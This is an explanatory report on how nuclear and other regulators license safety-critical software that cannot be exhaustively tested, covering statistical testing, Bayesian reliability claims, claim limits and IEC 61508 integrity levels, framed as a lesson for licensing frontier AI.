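# Licensing safety-critical software that cannot be fully tested, and what this means for frontier AI

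## Licences, certificates and the software they cover

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure people or release dangerous material. It shuts down nuclear reactors, moves the control surfaces of airliners, applies the brakes of cars and sets the dose in radiotherapy machines. In most of these fields, and in most countries, a public authority must approve the product before anyone may operate or sell it, so the authority has to judge the software inside. It cannot test everything the software might do, because there are far too many possible cases. Over about four decades, regulators have therefore developed other grounds for approving such software, approving it within limits, or rejecting it. Developers and governments now face a similar decision over frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The shutdown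 system of a nuclear reactor is a good place to start, because its job is simple and nuclear regulators have published their reasoning about it at length.

### What a licensing body decides

*Inspection of Safety Critical Software*, by Asmis, a former director at Canada's nuclear regulator, describes how licensing works. The law bars the public from an activity, such as handling radioactive material, and then allows it for those who can show that they will do it safely. The regulator decides whether the evidence gives reasonable assurance of safe operation. It does not design or run the plant, and the licensee remains responsible for safety, much as the pilot, not the transport ministry, is responsible for a flight. To reach a decision, the regulator's staff think up accidents (the classic one is a broken pipe that drains the cooling water from the reactor), work out the consequences, and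 estimate the likelihood of those with serious consequences. If the design passes this review, the regulator issues a licence, most likely with conditions, and then inspects the plant to check that the licensee meets them.

A licence is legal permission to operate a plant or product. For example, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches numbered conditions to the licence for a British nuclear site. *Safety systems* (2024), an ONR guide for its inspectors, links shutdown equipment to six of these conditions, including the duties to review safety periodically and to examine, maintain and test the equipment.

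A consent is narrower than a licence. It is the regulator's agreement to one particular step by an existing licence holder. For example, ONR can require a reactor's operator to obtain its consent before restarting the reactor after a periodic maintenance shutdown. The restart is then a gate, meaning a point that a system may not pass until a named decision-maker accepts stated evidence.

A certificate records a formal finding that something meets a stated standard, for instance that a pressure sensor with a small program inside it complies with an industrial safety standard. It does not by itself permit anything. The assessor is often a company that is neither the maker, nor the operator, nor the regulator. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) sets out the common position of regulators and technical advisers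 from nine countries. They accept such certificates as useful evidence, but say that certification does not demonstrate safety because it is not specific to the application or the plant. They have seen buyers assume that a certified device is safe everywhere. The certificate may cover an earlier version of the software, or the assessor may have put the caveats in a separate report that the buyer does not have at hand. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can also certify a whole reactor design, but a company still needs a licence to build and run the reactor.

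Under type approval, an authority examines a design once, and its approval covers every copy. In the European Union, for example, the authority approves a car model, and the manufacturer declares that each car conforms to it. Some countries do something similar for reactor components. They first approve the hardware and software independently of any plant, then approve the plant-specific features. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software considers the second stage essential because a program can be correct for one set of data and wrong for another.

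### A reactor trip system

To "trip" a reactor is to shut it down quickly. Sensors measure quantities such as pressure, temperature and neutron flux. The protection system compares each reading with a pre-set limit and sends a signal when the reading passes it. Other equipment then shuts the reactor down, typically by releasing control rods that drop into the core and stop the chain reaction.

Designers build several copies of this chain, called channels, each with its own sensor and output, and the channels vote. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, the reactor shuts down when at least two of the three channels call for it, so a single failed channel can neither prevent a shutdown nor cause a needless one. The system plays no part in the plant's normal operation. ONR's guide compares it to the net under a tightrope walker, which could be removed without affecting the walk.

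Older plants made the comparison and the vote with analogue electronics and relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes. Computers replaced them partly for convenience. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2021), guidance for its reviewers that was revised in 2024, credits digital equipment with significant benefits in operation and maintenance. A computer can also test itself while it waits, and can work out a limit from several measurements at once. According to Asmis, the Canadian regulator's staff did not want to forgo the safety advantages they saw in software, and they also saw that the decline of analogue control technology was itself bad for safety. But the NRC points out that functions once housed in separate equipment can end up in one computer system, with shared networks and power supplies, which makes it harder for engineers to trace what a single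 failure would do.

### Random and systematic failure

Relay contacts weld together, seals age and memory chips burn out. Nobody can predict when a particular part will go, but engineers can measure how often such parts fail by keeping records of many of them. These are random hardware failures, and extra channels are a good defence against them. Suppose that each of three channels has one chance in 100 of being dead at the moment the plant needs it, and that the channels die independently. A two-out-of-three vote then fails only if at least two are dead:

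3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Three mediocre channels thus make a system more than thirty times better than any one of them.

A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. Under the definition used by the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, only a change to the design, or to the manufacturing process, procedures or documents behind it, removes the failure. Replacing the computer does not help if the new one runs the same program. Hardware can also fail because of design mistakes, but software fails only in this way, because a program does not wear out.

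Voting does not protect against a mistake in code that all the channels share. If the mistake makes the program miss one demand in 100, all three copies miss the same demands, and the chance of failure stays at one in 100 however many channels the designer adds. For this reason, Asmis calls redundancy a "non-starter" for software. When several supposedly separate systems fail from one shared cause, it is called a common-cause failure.

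### Two ways of counting failures

Regulators who put a number on a shutdown system's reliability normally use its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails to act when needed. A program can have a pfd even though it always does the same thing in the same circumstances, because nobody knows whether the plant will ever produce the readings that expose a mistake present in the code from the start.

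The pfd that a plant needs follows from how often it will need the system:

accident frequency = demand frequency × pfd

If a fault occurs once in 100 years, and the regulator tolerates the resulting accident no more than once in 100,000 years, the shutdown system needs a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors to expect at least two redundant means of protection when the target pfd is between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴. It also warns them about "salami slicing", a form of cheating in which an applicant divides one frequent fault into many rare ones until each looks negligible. To guard against this, inspectors have to add up the frequencies of all the faults that require the same protection.

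A pfd makes little sense for a system that works continuously rather than on demand, such as the computer that adjusts a reactor's power minute by minute or the one that moves an airliner's control surfaces. Its failure may itself begin the accident, so engineers use a rate of dangerous failures per hour of operation. The two figures are easy to confuse. A rate of 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and it matches a pfd of 10⁻⁴ only if the plant needs the shutdown system once a year. With ten demands a year, the same pfd means a missed shutdown about once in 1,000 years instead of once in 10,000.

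### What "correct" means

Counting failures requires a specification that defines correct behaviour. "Shut down if the pressure is too high" is too vague. The specification must state what pressure is too high and how long it must last before the program shuts down. It must also state what the program should do if a sensor gives a physically impossible reading or a technician has taken one channel out for repair. Without these details, a tester can observe what the program does but cannot judge whether it is correct.

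For this reason the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software wants the requirements to define, among other things, the boundaries of the system, the valid range of every input, the response to failed sensors and every mode in which the plant operates. It also distinguishes verification, which confirms that a product satisfies its specified requirements, from validation, which confirms that it suits its intended use. Software that faithfully carries out a mistaken specification can pass verification and still fail validation. This is a real danger because the experts who write the requirements together come from different disciplines and misunderstand each other, and experience shows that the resulting defects are hard to correct later. More formal wording reduces ambiguity, but fewer of the people involved can read it.

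### Why nobody can test every case

The obvious way to test a system against its specification is to try every input and compare each output with the required one. This works for some small circuits. McCluskey, in *Exhaustive and Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing*, treats it as economically practical for some combinational circuits, whose output depends only on the present input.

A trip computer has more possible inputs than that. Suppose it reads three sensors, each of which sends a 12-bit number with 2¹² = 4,096 possible values. Together they have 4,096³ = 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, possible combinations. At 1,000 tests a second, testing them all would take 2.18 years. *Specification of a Bounded Exhaustive Testing Study for a Software-based Embedded Digital Device* (Elks, Deloglos and colleagues, 2018) reaches the same figure for a program decision that depends on 36 yes-or-no conditions, which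 it describes as not uncommon in control software. A regulator might accept a two-year test, but a fourth sensor would multiply the time by 4,096, to about 8,900 years.

A program that remembers past readings needs far more tests. Trip programs usually keep past readings to smooth a noisy signal or detect a rapid rise. If the program with three sensors remembers just one previous reading from each, the tester has to cover every pair of successive readings, which requires 2⁷² tests, or about 4.7 × 10²¹. These would take some 150 billion years at 1,000 tests a second, and about 150,000 years at a billion tests a second.

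Elks and colleagues report that the NRC allowed an applicant to set aside common-cause failure in software by testing every combination of inputs and every sequence of device states, and checking every output. They add that this has never proved practical for a typical instrumentation and control device. The NRC itself concedes that, except for a few very simple designs, digital systems "cannot be fully tested". Testers instead group inputs that the program should treat alike and try a few from each group, with special attention to the boundaries of each group. This greatly reduces the work, but it relies on the program actually treating all the inputs in a group alike.

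Engineers routinely make a comparable assumption about steel and concrete, which physics supports. If a beam carries one tonne and carries ten, it will carry five. Asmis gives the example of a reactor's containment building, which Canadian licensees had to test at 1.15 times its design pressure. Once it had held, the regulator expected it to hold at every lower pressure and somewhat above the test pressure too. No such law applies to a program, so even two tests that lie very close together don't guarantee the result at an untested point between them.

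An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the trip program smooths the pressure signal by adding up the last nine readings and dividing by nine, and shuts the reactor down when the average exceeds 3,500. The programmer has stored the sum as a 16-bit number, which can go no higher than 32,767 and wraps round to a large negative value beyond that. The pressure then jumps to 4,095, the top of the scale.

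- From a steady 2,000, the sum reaches 32,665 on the seventh high reading. The average is above 3,500 and the reactor shuts down.
- From a steady 2,400, the sum reaches 31,770 on the sixth high reading, and again the reactor shuts down.
- From a steady 2,200, the sum is 31,170 after six high readings, slightly too low for a trip. The seventh takes it to 33,065, the number wraps round, the average turns negative, and the reactor keeps running.

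A tester who tried 2,000 and 2,400 would have seen both tests pass. A test from a cold start, with nine zeros in memory, would also pass, because the sum is 32,760 after eight readings. Since every channel runs the same program, voting between them would not catch the mistake. But an engineer who read the code looking for this kind of mistake would probably find it quickly.

Random tests drawn from realistic conditions can support a statistical claim about software's reliability, though only up to a limit, so Asmis goes too far in concluding that software testing is "purely anecdotal". The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software takes the more moderate position that, because testers cannot interpolate or extrapolate, they have to justify the amount of testing against the reliability the plant needs.

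### What regulators accept as evidence

The task force began in 1994 as a group of experts under the European Commission and published its first full consensus document in 2000. Its members now include regulators from Canada, China and South Korea as well as Europe. The NRC attends its meetings and reprints its document without endorsing it for regulatory use. The common positions are not legally binding. The document uses "shall" for requirements that all members agree a licensee needs to meet, and "should" for practices that most members support.

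The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software starts from the view that an assessment of software cannot stop at testing the finished code. It also wants evidence about the process that actually produced the software and about the competence of the people involved. In the case of the overflowing sum, evidence about the product would include the test results and an analysis of the code. Evidence about the process would include records showing that somebody independent of the programmers had checked each stage against the one before, and evidence about people would include those checkers' qualifications. Evidence about process and people is indirect, because a careful team can still make the mistake, but it counts because the direct evidence is bound to be incomplete.

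The members also agree that the regulator and the licensee must settle, at the start of the project, a plan for demonstrating safety. The plan identifies what evidence the licensee will produce, how and when it will do so, and how each item will support the demonstration. The plan is settled early because nobody can supervise a design process after it has finished, and because the members have seen software deficiencies cause costly delays to several nuclear safety systems. The licensee must also account for evidence against its own claims, such as failed tests.

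They hold that these positions still apply to artificial intelligence, including machine learning, which operators are considering using in nuclear plants. They do not present the positions as a step-by-step method. Compliance with standards is often not convincing by itself, and a collection of unrelated evidence may not be either, so some licensees set out a structured argument, or safety case. When the members compared their practices, they found that many of their countries had no systematic method for demonstrating that a software-based system is safe, apart from procedures that formalise the negotiation between licensee and regulator.

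## What testing can and cannot show

Nobody can test every input to a real trip computer, but a tester can take a random sample. In statistical testing, the tester works out the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs the system will receive in real use, then draws test cases from it at random and checks each response. Unlike hand-picked tests, this can support a figure for reliability. Showing higher reliability takes more tests. A few days of testing can be enough for a shutdown system that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands, but testing an airliner's flight controls to the reliability they need would take hundreds of thousands of years.

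### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose that a shutdown program has a pfd of p. One random test then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor wants this probability to be small, so that a program as bad as p would almost certainly have failed at least once. If C is the confidence that the assessor demands, the condition is

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

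Taking logarithms gives the number of tests that the program has to pass without a single failure:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Supporting a claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence requires ln(0.01) / ln(0.9999), or about 46,050, failure-free tests. When the claimed pfd, p, is small, the number of tests is very close to 4.6/p at 99% confidence and 3/p at 95%, the rule that *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives engineers. The rule holds for anything that testers sample at random, including AI models.

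| Claimed pfd | Failure-free tests, 95% confidence | Failure-free tests, 99% confidence | Time for the 99% figure at one test a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 | 8 hours |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 32 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 | 10½ months |

The 99% confidence level means that a program with a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁴ would have only a 1% chance of passing all 46,050 tests. It does not mean that the claim has a 99% chance of being true, which also depends on how plausible the claim was before testing.

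The table assumes that no test fails. If one does and the developer fixes the fault, the tests already passed were tests of a different program. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, points out that a bad repair can do unlimited damage, and that the only good reason to trust a repair is a long run without failure afterwards. The cautious course is therefore to treat the repaired program as new and count passed tests from zero again.

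For a system that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours of operation instead of number of tests. The failure-free time needed is −ln(1 − C) divided by the claimed failure rate, where C is the confidence level. Littlewood gives one failure in a billion flight hours as the kind of requirement that aircraft flight control must meet. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years.

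### Testing for extreme reliability

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long an engineer would have to run a life-critical system before seeing it fail. The requirement it uses is a chance of failure of no more than one in a billion during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testing would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy, 114,000 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. These figures assume that the test stops at the first failure, which keeps it as short as possible but makes the resulting estimate very uncertain. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant computers cost so much that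 testers could rarely afford more than ten.

Developers also have data on the failures they found and repaired during development. A reliability-growth model fits a trend to those failures and extends it, so that the developer can estimate the reliability of the latest version without testing it from scratch. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In the first program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.00077 after six, and on the fitted line each repair cut it by a factor of about four. A flight computer that takes ten inputs a second would need a chance of failure per input of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. According to the fitted line, the developer would reach that level after removing 23 bugs, but the 23rd would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years. For the six programs, the time to find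 the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these figures are optimistic, since for the first program they depend on a line through six points holding for another 17 bugs.

Testing finds the frequent faults first. As these are removed, the remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. He also describes a command and control system that had reached an average of 289 seconds between failures after 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of testing. After 130 failures and nearly twelve times as much testing, the average had not quite quadrupled.

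Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs infrequently. Testing time depends on how many inputs the system handles during its mission and how fast a tester can run each test. At a tenth of a second per test, and with the same ten-hour requirement, a system that takes ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, one that takes an input every hour needs 32 years, and one that takes an input every month needs 16 days. Butler and Finelli expected few real-time systems to benefit, because slow systems usually do more work on each input and checking an answer can take longer than computing it.

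A reactor trip system comes close to this exception. The plant may need it once a year, a simulated demand may last a minute, and the target is 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁹. This helps explain why the nuclear industry quantifies software reliability and aviation does not. When the ATLAS consortium reviewed practice across industries for ONR in 2022, it found that aviation deliberately leaves software failure rates out of its final risk figures because, according to the industry's software standard, the available methods do not give enough confidence. But the consortium found no consensus in the nuclear industry on how to measure software reliability, or even on whether the idea makes sense.

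### What prior belief can add

Before testing a program, assessors already know who wrote it, how the team checked it, and perhaps how similar products have behaved. Bayesian statistics lets them use this knowledge to set a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. After the tests, they shift probability towards the rates that best fit the results.

With a flat prior, which treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the assessor can be 99% sure of a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or better after 46,049 failure-free tests, one fewer than before. In this setting, the 99% is the probability that the claim is true, which is how Ladkin and Littlewood explain confidence levels.

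In 1993 Littlewood and his colleague Strigini used a Bayesian argument to show how little a clean record proves about extreme reliability. Suppose that a system has run for t₀ hours without failure and that the assessor had no prior preference among failure rates. The probability that it will survive another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

which is one half when t equals t₀. A year without failure gives an even chance of another year without failure, and nothing better. To be 99% sure of surviving the next ten hours, the assessor has to have seen 990 hours without failure.

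A more favourable prior improves the odds. If the prior declines exponentially as the failure rate rises, it has the same effect as some number b of extra failure-free hours. After t₀ hours of testing without failure, the probability of a further t hours without failure becomes (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t). Suppose an assessor has tested a system for a year, or 8,760 hours, without failure and wants an even chance that it will run for another billion hours without failing. The prior must then be equivalent to 999,991,240 failure-free hours. The year of testing provides less than one part in 100,000 of the support for the conclusion, which therefore depends almost entirely on what the assessor believed before testing.

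Littlewood examines the possible sources of such a belief and finds each weaker than direct observation. Very few data connect a method of development with the reliability of the software in use, and even good data would describe only the average product of that method. An assessor also cannot multiply together the failure probabilities of separately written versions, because experiments show that they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. He says this limits what anyone can know before a system enters service. Engineers may still have achieved the reliability, and the later safety records of recent airliners support their makers' claims. But equally competent engineers produced the software of the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed disastrously.

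Few experts can honestly state a whole prior. An assessor might say, "I am 90% sure that the pfd is 10⁻⁴ or better", but have no opinion about how the remaining 10% is spread. Conservative Bayesian methods use only the part that the assessor is willing to state, and give the most pessimistic answer that any prior consistent with it would produce.

In this example, the worst prior before any testing puts 90% of the weight on exactly 10⁻⁴ and the other 10% on a program that always fails. The assessor then has to allow for about one chance in ten that the program will fail on the next demand. A few successful tests rule out a program that always fails, so the worst case moves to a program just good enough to have passed the tests so far. After n failure-free tests, with n at least in the hundreds, the most pessimistic chance of failure on the next demand is close to

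10⁻⁴ + 0.04/n

The figure is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ after 460 tests and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ after 4,600. So a modest amount of testing can turn a vague opinion into a usable figure, but no amount of testing will bring that figure below 10⁻⁴, because the assessor never said that the program was better than that.

The result changes if the assessor is 90% sure that the program contains no relevant faults. The first term then vanishes, and 46,000 failure-free tests bring the pessimistic figure down to about 9 × 10⁻⁷. Ladkin and Littlewood mention research that combines test results with evidence of freedom from faults in this way. But the method makes worst-case assumptions only about what the assessor has not specified, so if the 90% is too high, the resulting figure will be too low.

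### When the sample misleads

All these calculations depend on conditions that someone has to show are met. Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper partly because assessors had told them about developers who simply wanted to put their figures into the formula and read off a grade.

The test cases must come from the true operational profile. Suppose one real demand in 1,000 involves a combination of readings that nobody thought to include, and the program always fails on it. The program can pass 46,050 tests, or 46 million, and its pfd will still be at least 10⁻³. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software with a maintenance mode, triggered by a particular combination of inputs, in which the program stops performing its safety function. The maker knows the combination, but the customer may not. If the customer's plant sometimes produces it, the system will fail there even if it has never failed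 elsewhere. They conclude that the distribution of inputs in the evidence must be identical to the distribution in use, which no engineer can literally achieve. The problem is worse for a reactor, because the demands that matter are accidents and hardly any plant has records of real ones. Testers have to generate them from a computer model of the reactor, and the model may be wrong.

Something outside the list of inputs may also affect the software. In another of their examples, a developer had made a special effort to keep a moderately critical application from depending on satellite navigation signals, and assured assessors that it did not depend on them at all. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

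The formula also multiplies probabilities together, which is valid only if the result of one test does not affect the next. Programs with memory, such as the earlier trip program that averages its last nine readings, do not meet this condition. Testers can fix this by counting a whole sequence of readings as one test and returning the program to the same fixed state before each test. This suits the many protection systems that reset themselves after each demand, but it can miss faults that take a long time to develop. If a counter overflows after 200 days of continuous running, one-minute tests that each begin with a reset will never reveal it. One aviation specialist told the ATLAS consortium that models which treat software as a series of independent trials are flawed and lead to overconfidence.

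Finally, testing needs an oracle, a person or program that recognises every failure. No person can judge 46,050 results reliably, so the oracle is normally another program, and a mistake in it can hide a mistake in the program under test. If the oracle detects only half of all failures, at random, the lowest pfd the assessor can claim doubles. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, the tests put no limit on how common that kind is. The danger is greatest when the same people wrote both programs or both follow the same specification, because the two will then give the same wrong answer.

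### Claims from past use

A supplier with thousands of devices already in service may offer their record in place of tests. Engineers call this a "proven in use" argument, and it uses the same mathematics as testing. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software allows convincing operating experience as additional support for existing software.

Even a very long record without failures may not show that software is reliable enough. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a customer who wants to run critical software on a commercial operating system and has logs of 100 million hours without a relevant failure. The customer needs to show fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, which at 99% confidence would take only 46 million hours if each hour were an independent trial. But an operating system carries information forward from one moment to the next, so the smallest independent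 trial is everything that happens between switching it on and switching it off. The logs would have to contain every input during that time, with its timing. No two such histories are ever the same, and the ones on record are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. The customer would also have to show that future use will follow the same distribution, and Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how anyone could do that in practice. Even switching the machine off may not make the trials independent, because Linux leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up and uses the contents to generate random numbers.

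Operating records are also weaker than tests because they depend on users to report the failures they notice, whereas a test has an oracle, a second program that checks every answer. A shutdown device may stop working without any sign until an accident occurs and it is needed. Hours of operation are especially weak evidence for such a device, because the relevant measure is how many real demands it has met, which may be none. Littlewood adds that operating systems differ greatly in reliability from one site to another, and that no one can yet use results from one environment to calculate reliability in another.

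A long record still has some value. It makes gross faults unlikely, and the conditions may hold closely enough for a simple device that resets itself after every operation and is used for the same purpose in the same sort of plant, but the applicant must show that they do.

### What testers have achieved

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that many useful numerical claims are far more modest than the figures, such as 10⁻⁹, that critics usually have in mind. At Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, where Ashmore works, a simple test set-up on ordinary computers ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. The oracle took most of that time, and the program under test could have handled about a million cases a second alone. A claim of 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million tests, which one core could run in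 four hours. Some programs are small enough to test completely. With 32 cores, the set-up could test every combination of three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, about 134 million cases, in less than a day. For a monitoring program, it may be enough to test every input that should trigger a shutdown.

Ashmore also argues that refusing to estimate a program's failure probability can lead people to spend money on the wrong part of a design. Suppose an accident happens if component C fails, which has probability 10⁻⁵, or if a program and its mechanical back-up both fail. The back-up fails once in 100 times. An analyst who assumes that the program is practically perfect will conclude that C is the main danger and spend money on improving it. But if the evidence supports a failure probability no lower than 10⁻² for the program, the pair fails with probability 10⁻⁴, ten times as often as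 C. Even an estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten would be enough to identify the correct part to improve. Ashmore accepts that the method does not suit every program. For a system that works continuously in real time, the same 10⁻⁶ claim would take 4.6 million hours of testing, or more than 500 years.

British nuclear practice has moved some way towards this view. The first big case was the primary protection system of the Sizewell B reactor, which contained about 100,000 lines of code. The original requirement was a pfd of 10⁻⁴. According to Littlewood, the developers had tested the system intensively before licensing, but the tests did not represent the demands of real operation, so nobody could calculate its reliability from them. The experts who weighed all the evidence agreed that it justified only 10⁻³. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety, which took in a much simpler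 hard-wired back-up, showed that 10⁻³ was enough. Engineers ran a large statistical test on the software only after the plant was licensed.

For newer reactors, companies have planned such tests in advance. The fullest public account is *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*, which the University of Bristol submitted to the national assessment of university research. In 2017, EDF proposed running 50,000 tests on the final version of the protection system at Hinkley Point C, aiming for 99% confidence. If none fails, the formula gives an upper bound on the pfd of about 9.2 × 10⁻⁵, just under 10⁻⁴. Hitachi and Westinghouse made similar plans for reactors they hoped to build in Britain. In the same account, an ONR inspector says the Bristol research was a major factor in the regulator's decision to recommend statistical testing in its guidance. The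 university wrote the account to show the benefits of its own research, and the reactor figures describe planned tests rather than results.

*Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes tests on smaller equipment, specifically relays that protect large electric motors. The tests supported a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 10⁻² and cost between £50,000 and £70,000. The work took about two years, partly because of the pandemic, and the engineers needed three to six months just to specify the tests.

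Another of her cases shows that random tests can also find faults. A device had to raise an alarm when the strain in a structure changed by more than 60 units within seven seconds. EDF ran over 3,000 tests of about a minute each, with randomly varied changes in strain, and in about a tenth of them added a fault such as a broken wire or a loss of power. The device missed some changes that were only just large enough to require an alarm, because it rounded the time interval in its settings down to the nearest five seconds, which the manufacturer had not documented. Earlier testing had been extensive but had not covered this alarm. The engineers changed the settings and, as Littlewood's argument requires, ran a fresh set of tests, all of which passed. By the formula, 3,000 tests without a failure support a pfd of about 10⁻³ at 95% confidence.

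The appropriate confidence level is still disputed. According to the ATLAS report, ONR expects 95% to 99% when a company shows that a particular safety system meets its target, but accepts lower confidence in the models that add up risk across a whole plant. The other figures in those models are best estimates, so a cautious figure for software can make software look like the plant's biggest danger when it is not. Lower confidence also requires far fewer tests. At 50% confidence, a claim of 10⁻⁴ needs only about 6,900 failure-free tests.

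### The claim limit

The Bristol researchers have proposed running software on many simulated computers at once, which would weaken Butler and Finelli's point about the cost of test copies. But faster testing only increases n. It doesn't make the operational profile more accurate or the oracle more reliable, and these matter more as the claim becomes more ambitious. Running millions of cases overnight is therefore not enough reason for regulators to accept 10⁻⁶ or better. Testers can support a claim of 10⁻³ even if they have overlooked situations that make up one demand in 10,000. To support 10⁻⁶, everything they have overlooked or misjudged must add up to less than one demand in a million, and they would have to know this about accidents that have never happened.

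Regulators set a claim limit, the highest reliability they will normally accept for a single software-based system, whatever its developer claims. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software treats any claim of a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 10⁻⁴ for a single system with extreme caution. At roughly that level, testers can still run enough tests on a shutdown system, and the assumptions behind the tests are still believable. The task force's members also want the software's required reliability stated openly, while accepting that a licensee cannot demonstrate it as convincingly as other requirements.

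The limit on claimed reliability is much lower for software with no supporting evidence. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment told the ATLAS consortium that, following ONR's guidance, it assumes such software will fail at least 0.3 times a year. The developer has to support each improvement on that figure, down to 10⁻⁴, with evidence. A plant that needs 10⁻⁶ has to get the rest of its protection from a different system.

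## Integrity levels

When designers divide a plant's protection between several systems, each system has its own reliability target, and its software developers need to know how much care that target demands. Most industries tell them with an integrity level, a grade that links a target for how much risk the system must remove to a set of methods the developers must use. Stricter targets require more demanding methods. But a team can use every required method and still miss the target, so evidence that it followed the methods does not establish that the system is reliable enough.

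### The bands of IEC 61508

The most general scheme is IEC 61508, a standard for electronic and programmable safety equipment in any industry. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes it, and other standards adapt it for machinery, railways and chemical plants. The IEC's overview of the standard (IEC, 2022) explains that designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures. As systems became more complex, systematic failures needed much more attention, which led to the idea of a safety integrity level (SIL).

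A SIL belongs to a safety function, which is an action that a system must perform to prevent or limit a particular accident. In IEC's example, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. There are four levels:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand (pfd) | Risk reduction (1/pfd) | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
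| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The last column is for functions that work continuously or that the plant needs more than once a year. The two scales roughly agree at one demand a year.

Each band covers a factor of ten, so the level alone does not give the exact target. IEC's valve needs a risk reduction of 150, and another SIL 2 function might need 900. The edges of the bands are also easy to misread. One IEC slide puts a risk reduction of 80 in SIL 2, although the table on the same slide puts it in SIL 1.

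### From a tolerable accident rate to a level

Suppose that the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The regulator will tolerate a burst vessel no more than 0.000005 times a year, or once in 200,000 years. If a software-based shutdown system is the only protection, it needs

pfd = 0.000005 / 0.1 = 0.00005

This is in the SIL 4 band. It is also beyond the claim limit of about 10⁻⁴ that nuclear regulators apply to a single software-based system, as is the whole of SIL 4. The designer therefore adds a mechanical relief valve that fails to open once in 100 demands. The vessel now bursts only if the valve and the software both fail:

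0.1 × 0.01 × pfd = 0.000005, so pfd = 0.005

The software now needs only SIL 2 because the plant depends on it less, although the program itself is unchanged. At 99% confidence, a statistical test would take about 92,100 failure-free demands for the earlier, stricter target and takes 919 for the new one.

The calculation multiplies the two failure probabilities, which is valid only if the valve and the software fail independently. If a blocked pipe cuts both off from the vessel once in 1,000 demands, the vessel will burst at least 0.0001 times a year, however good the software is. That is 20 times the tolerable rate.

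The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software forbids designers from avoiding the strict levels by combining several mediocre programs. An applicant may not claim a pfd of 10⁻⁴ by combining four software-based systems with a pfd of 10⁻¹ each, because programs tend to fail together. Even when there are several systems, each must contain software of the highest possible quality.

### What a level demands of the developers

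The level determines how the team must work. The software part of IEC 61508 lists techniques for each stage of development and grades how strongly it recommends each one at each SIL. For example, it recommends that tests execute every statement in the program at SIL 1 and highly recommends it from SIL 2 upwards. It makes no recommendation about formal proof at SIL 1, recommends it at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and highly recommends it at SIL 4. A team may leave out a highly recommended technique, but it must explain why and get the assessor's agreement.

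The level also determines who may check the work. At SIL 1, a colleague who did not work on the system can assess the safety of the whole system, but at SIL 4 the assessor must come from a separate organisation. The developers must keep records of each stage so that the assessor can trace a requirement through the design and code to the test that checks it. IEC (2010) adds requirements for tools such as compilers, for the information that operators need, and for anyone who modifies the software later.

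These requirements extend far beyond programming because most of the mistakes occur elsewhere. IEC's overview cites a British study of 34 incidents in which control systems failed. The main cause lay in the specification in 44% of cases, in design and implementation in 15%, and in installation and commissioning in 6%. Operation and maintenance accounted for 15%, and changes after the system entered service for 20%. The sample is small and limited to chemical plants and machinery, but it suggests that better coding alone would prevent only a minority of failures.

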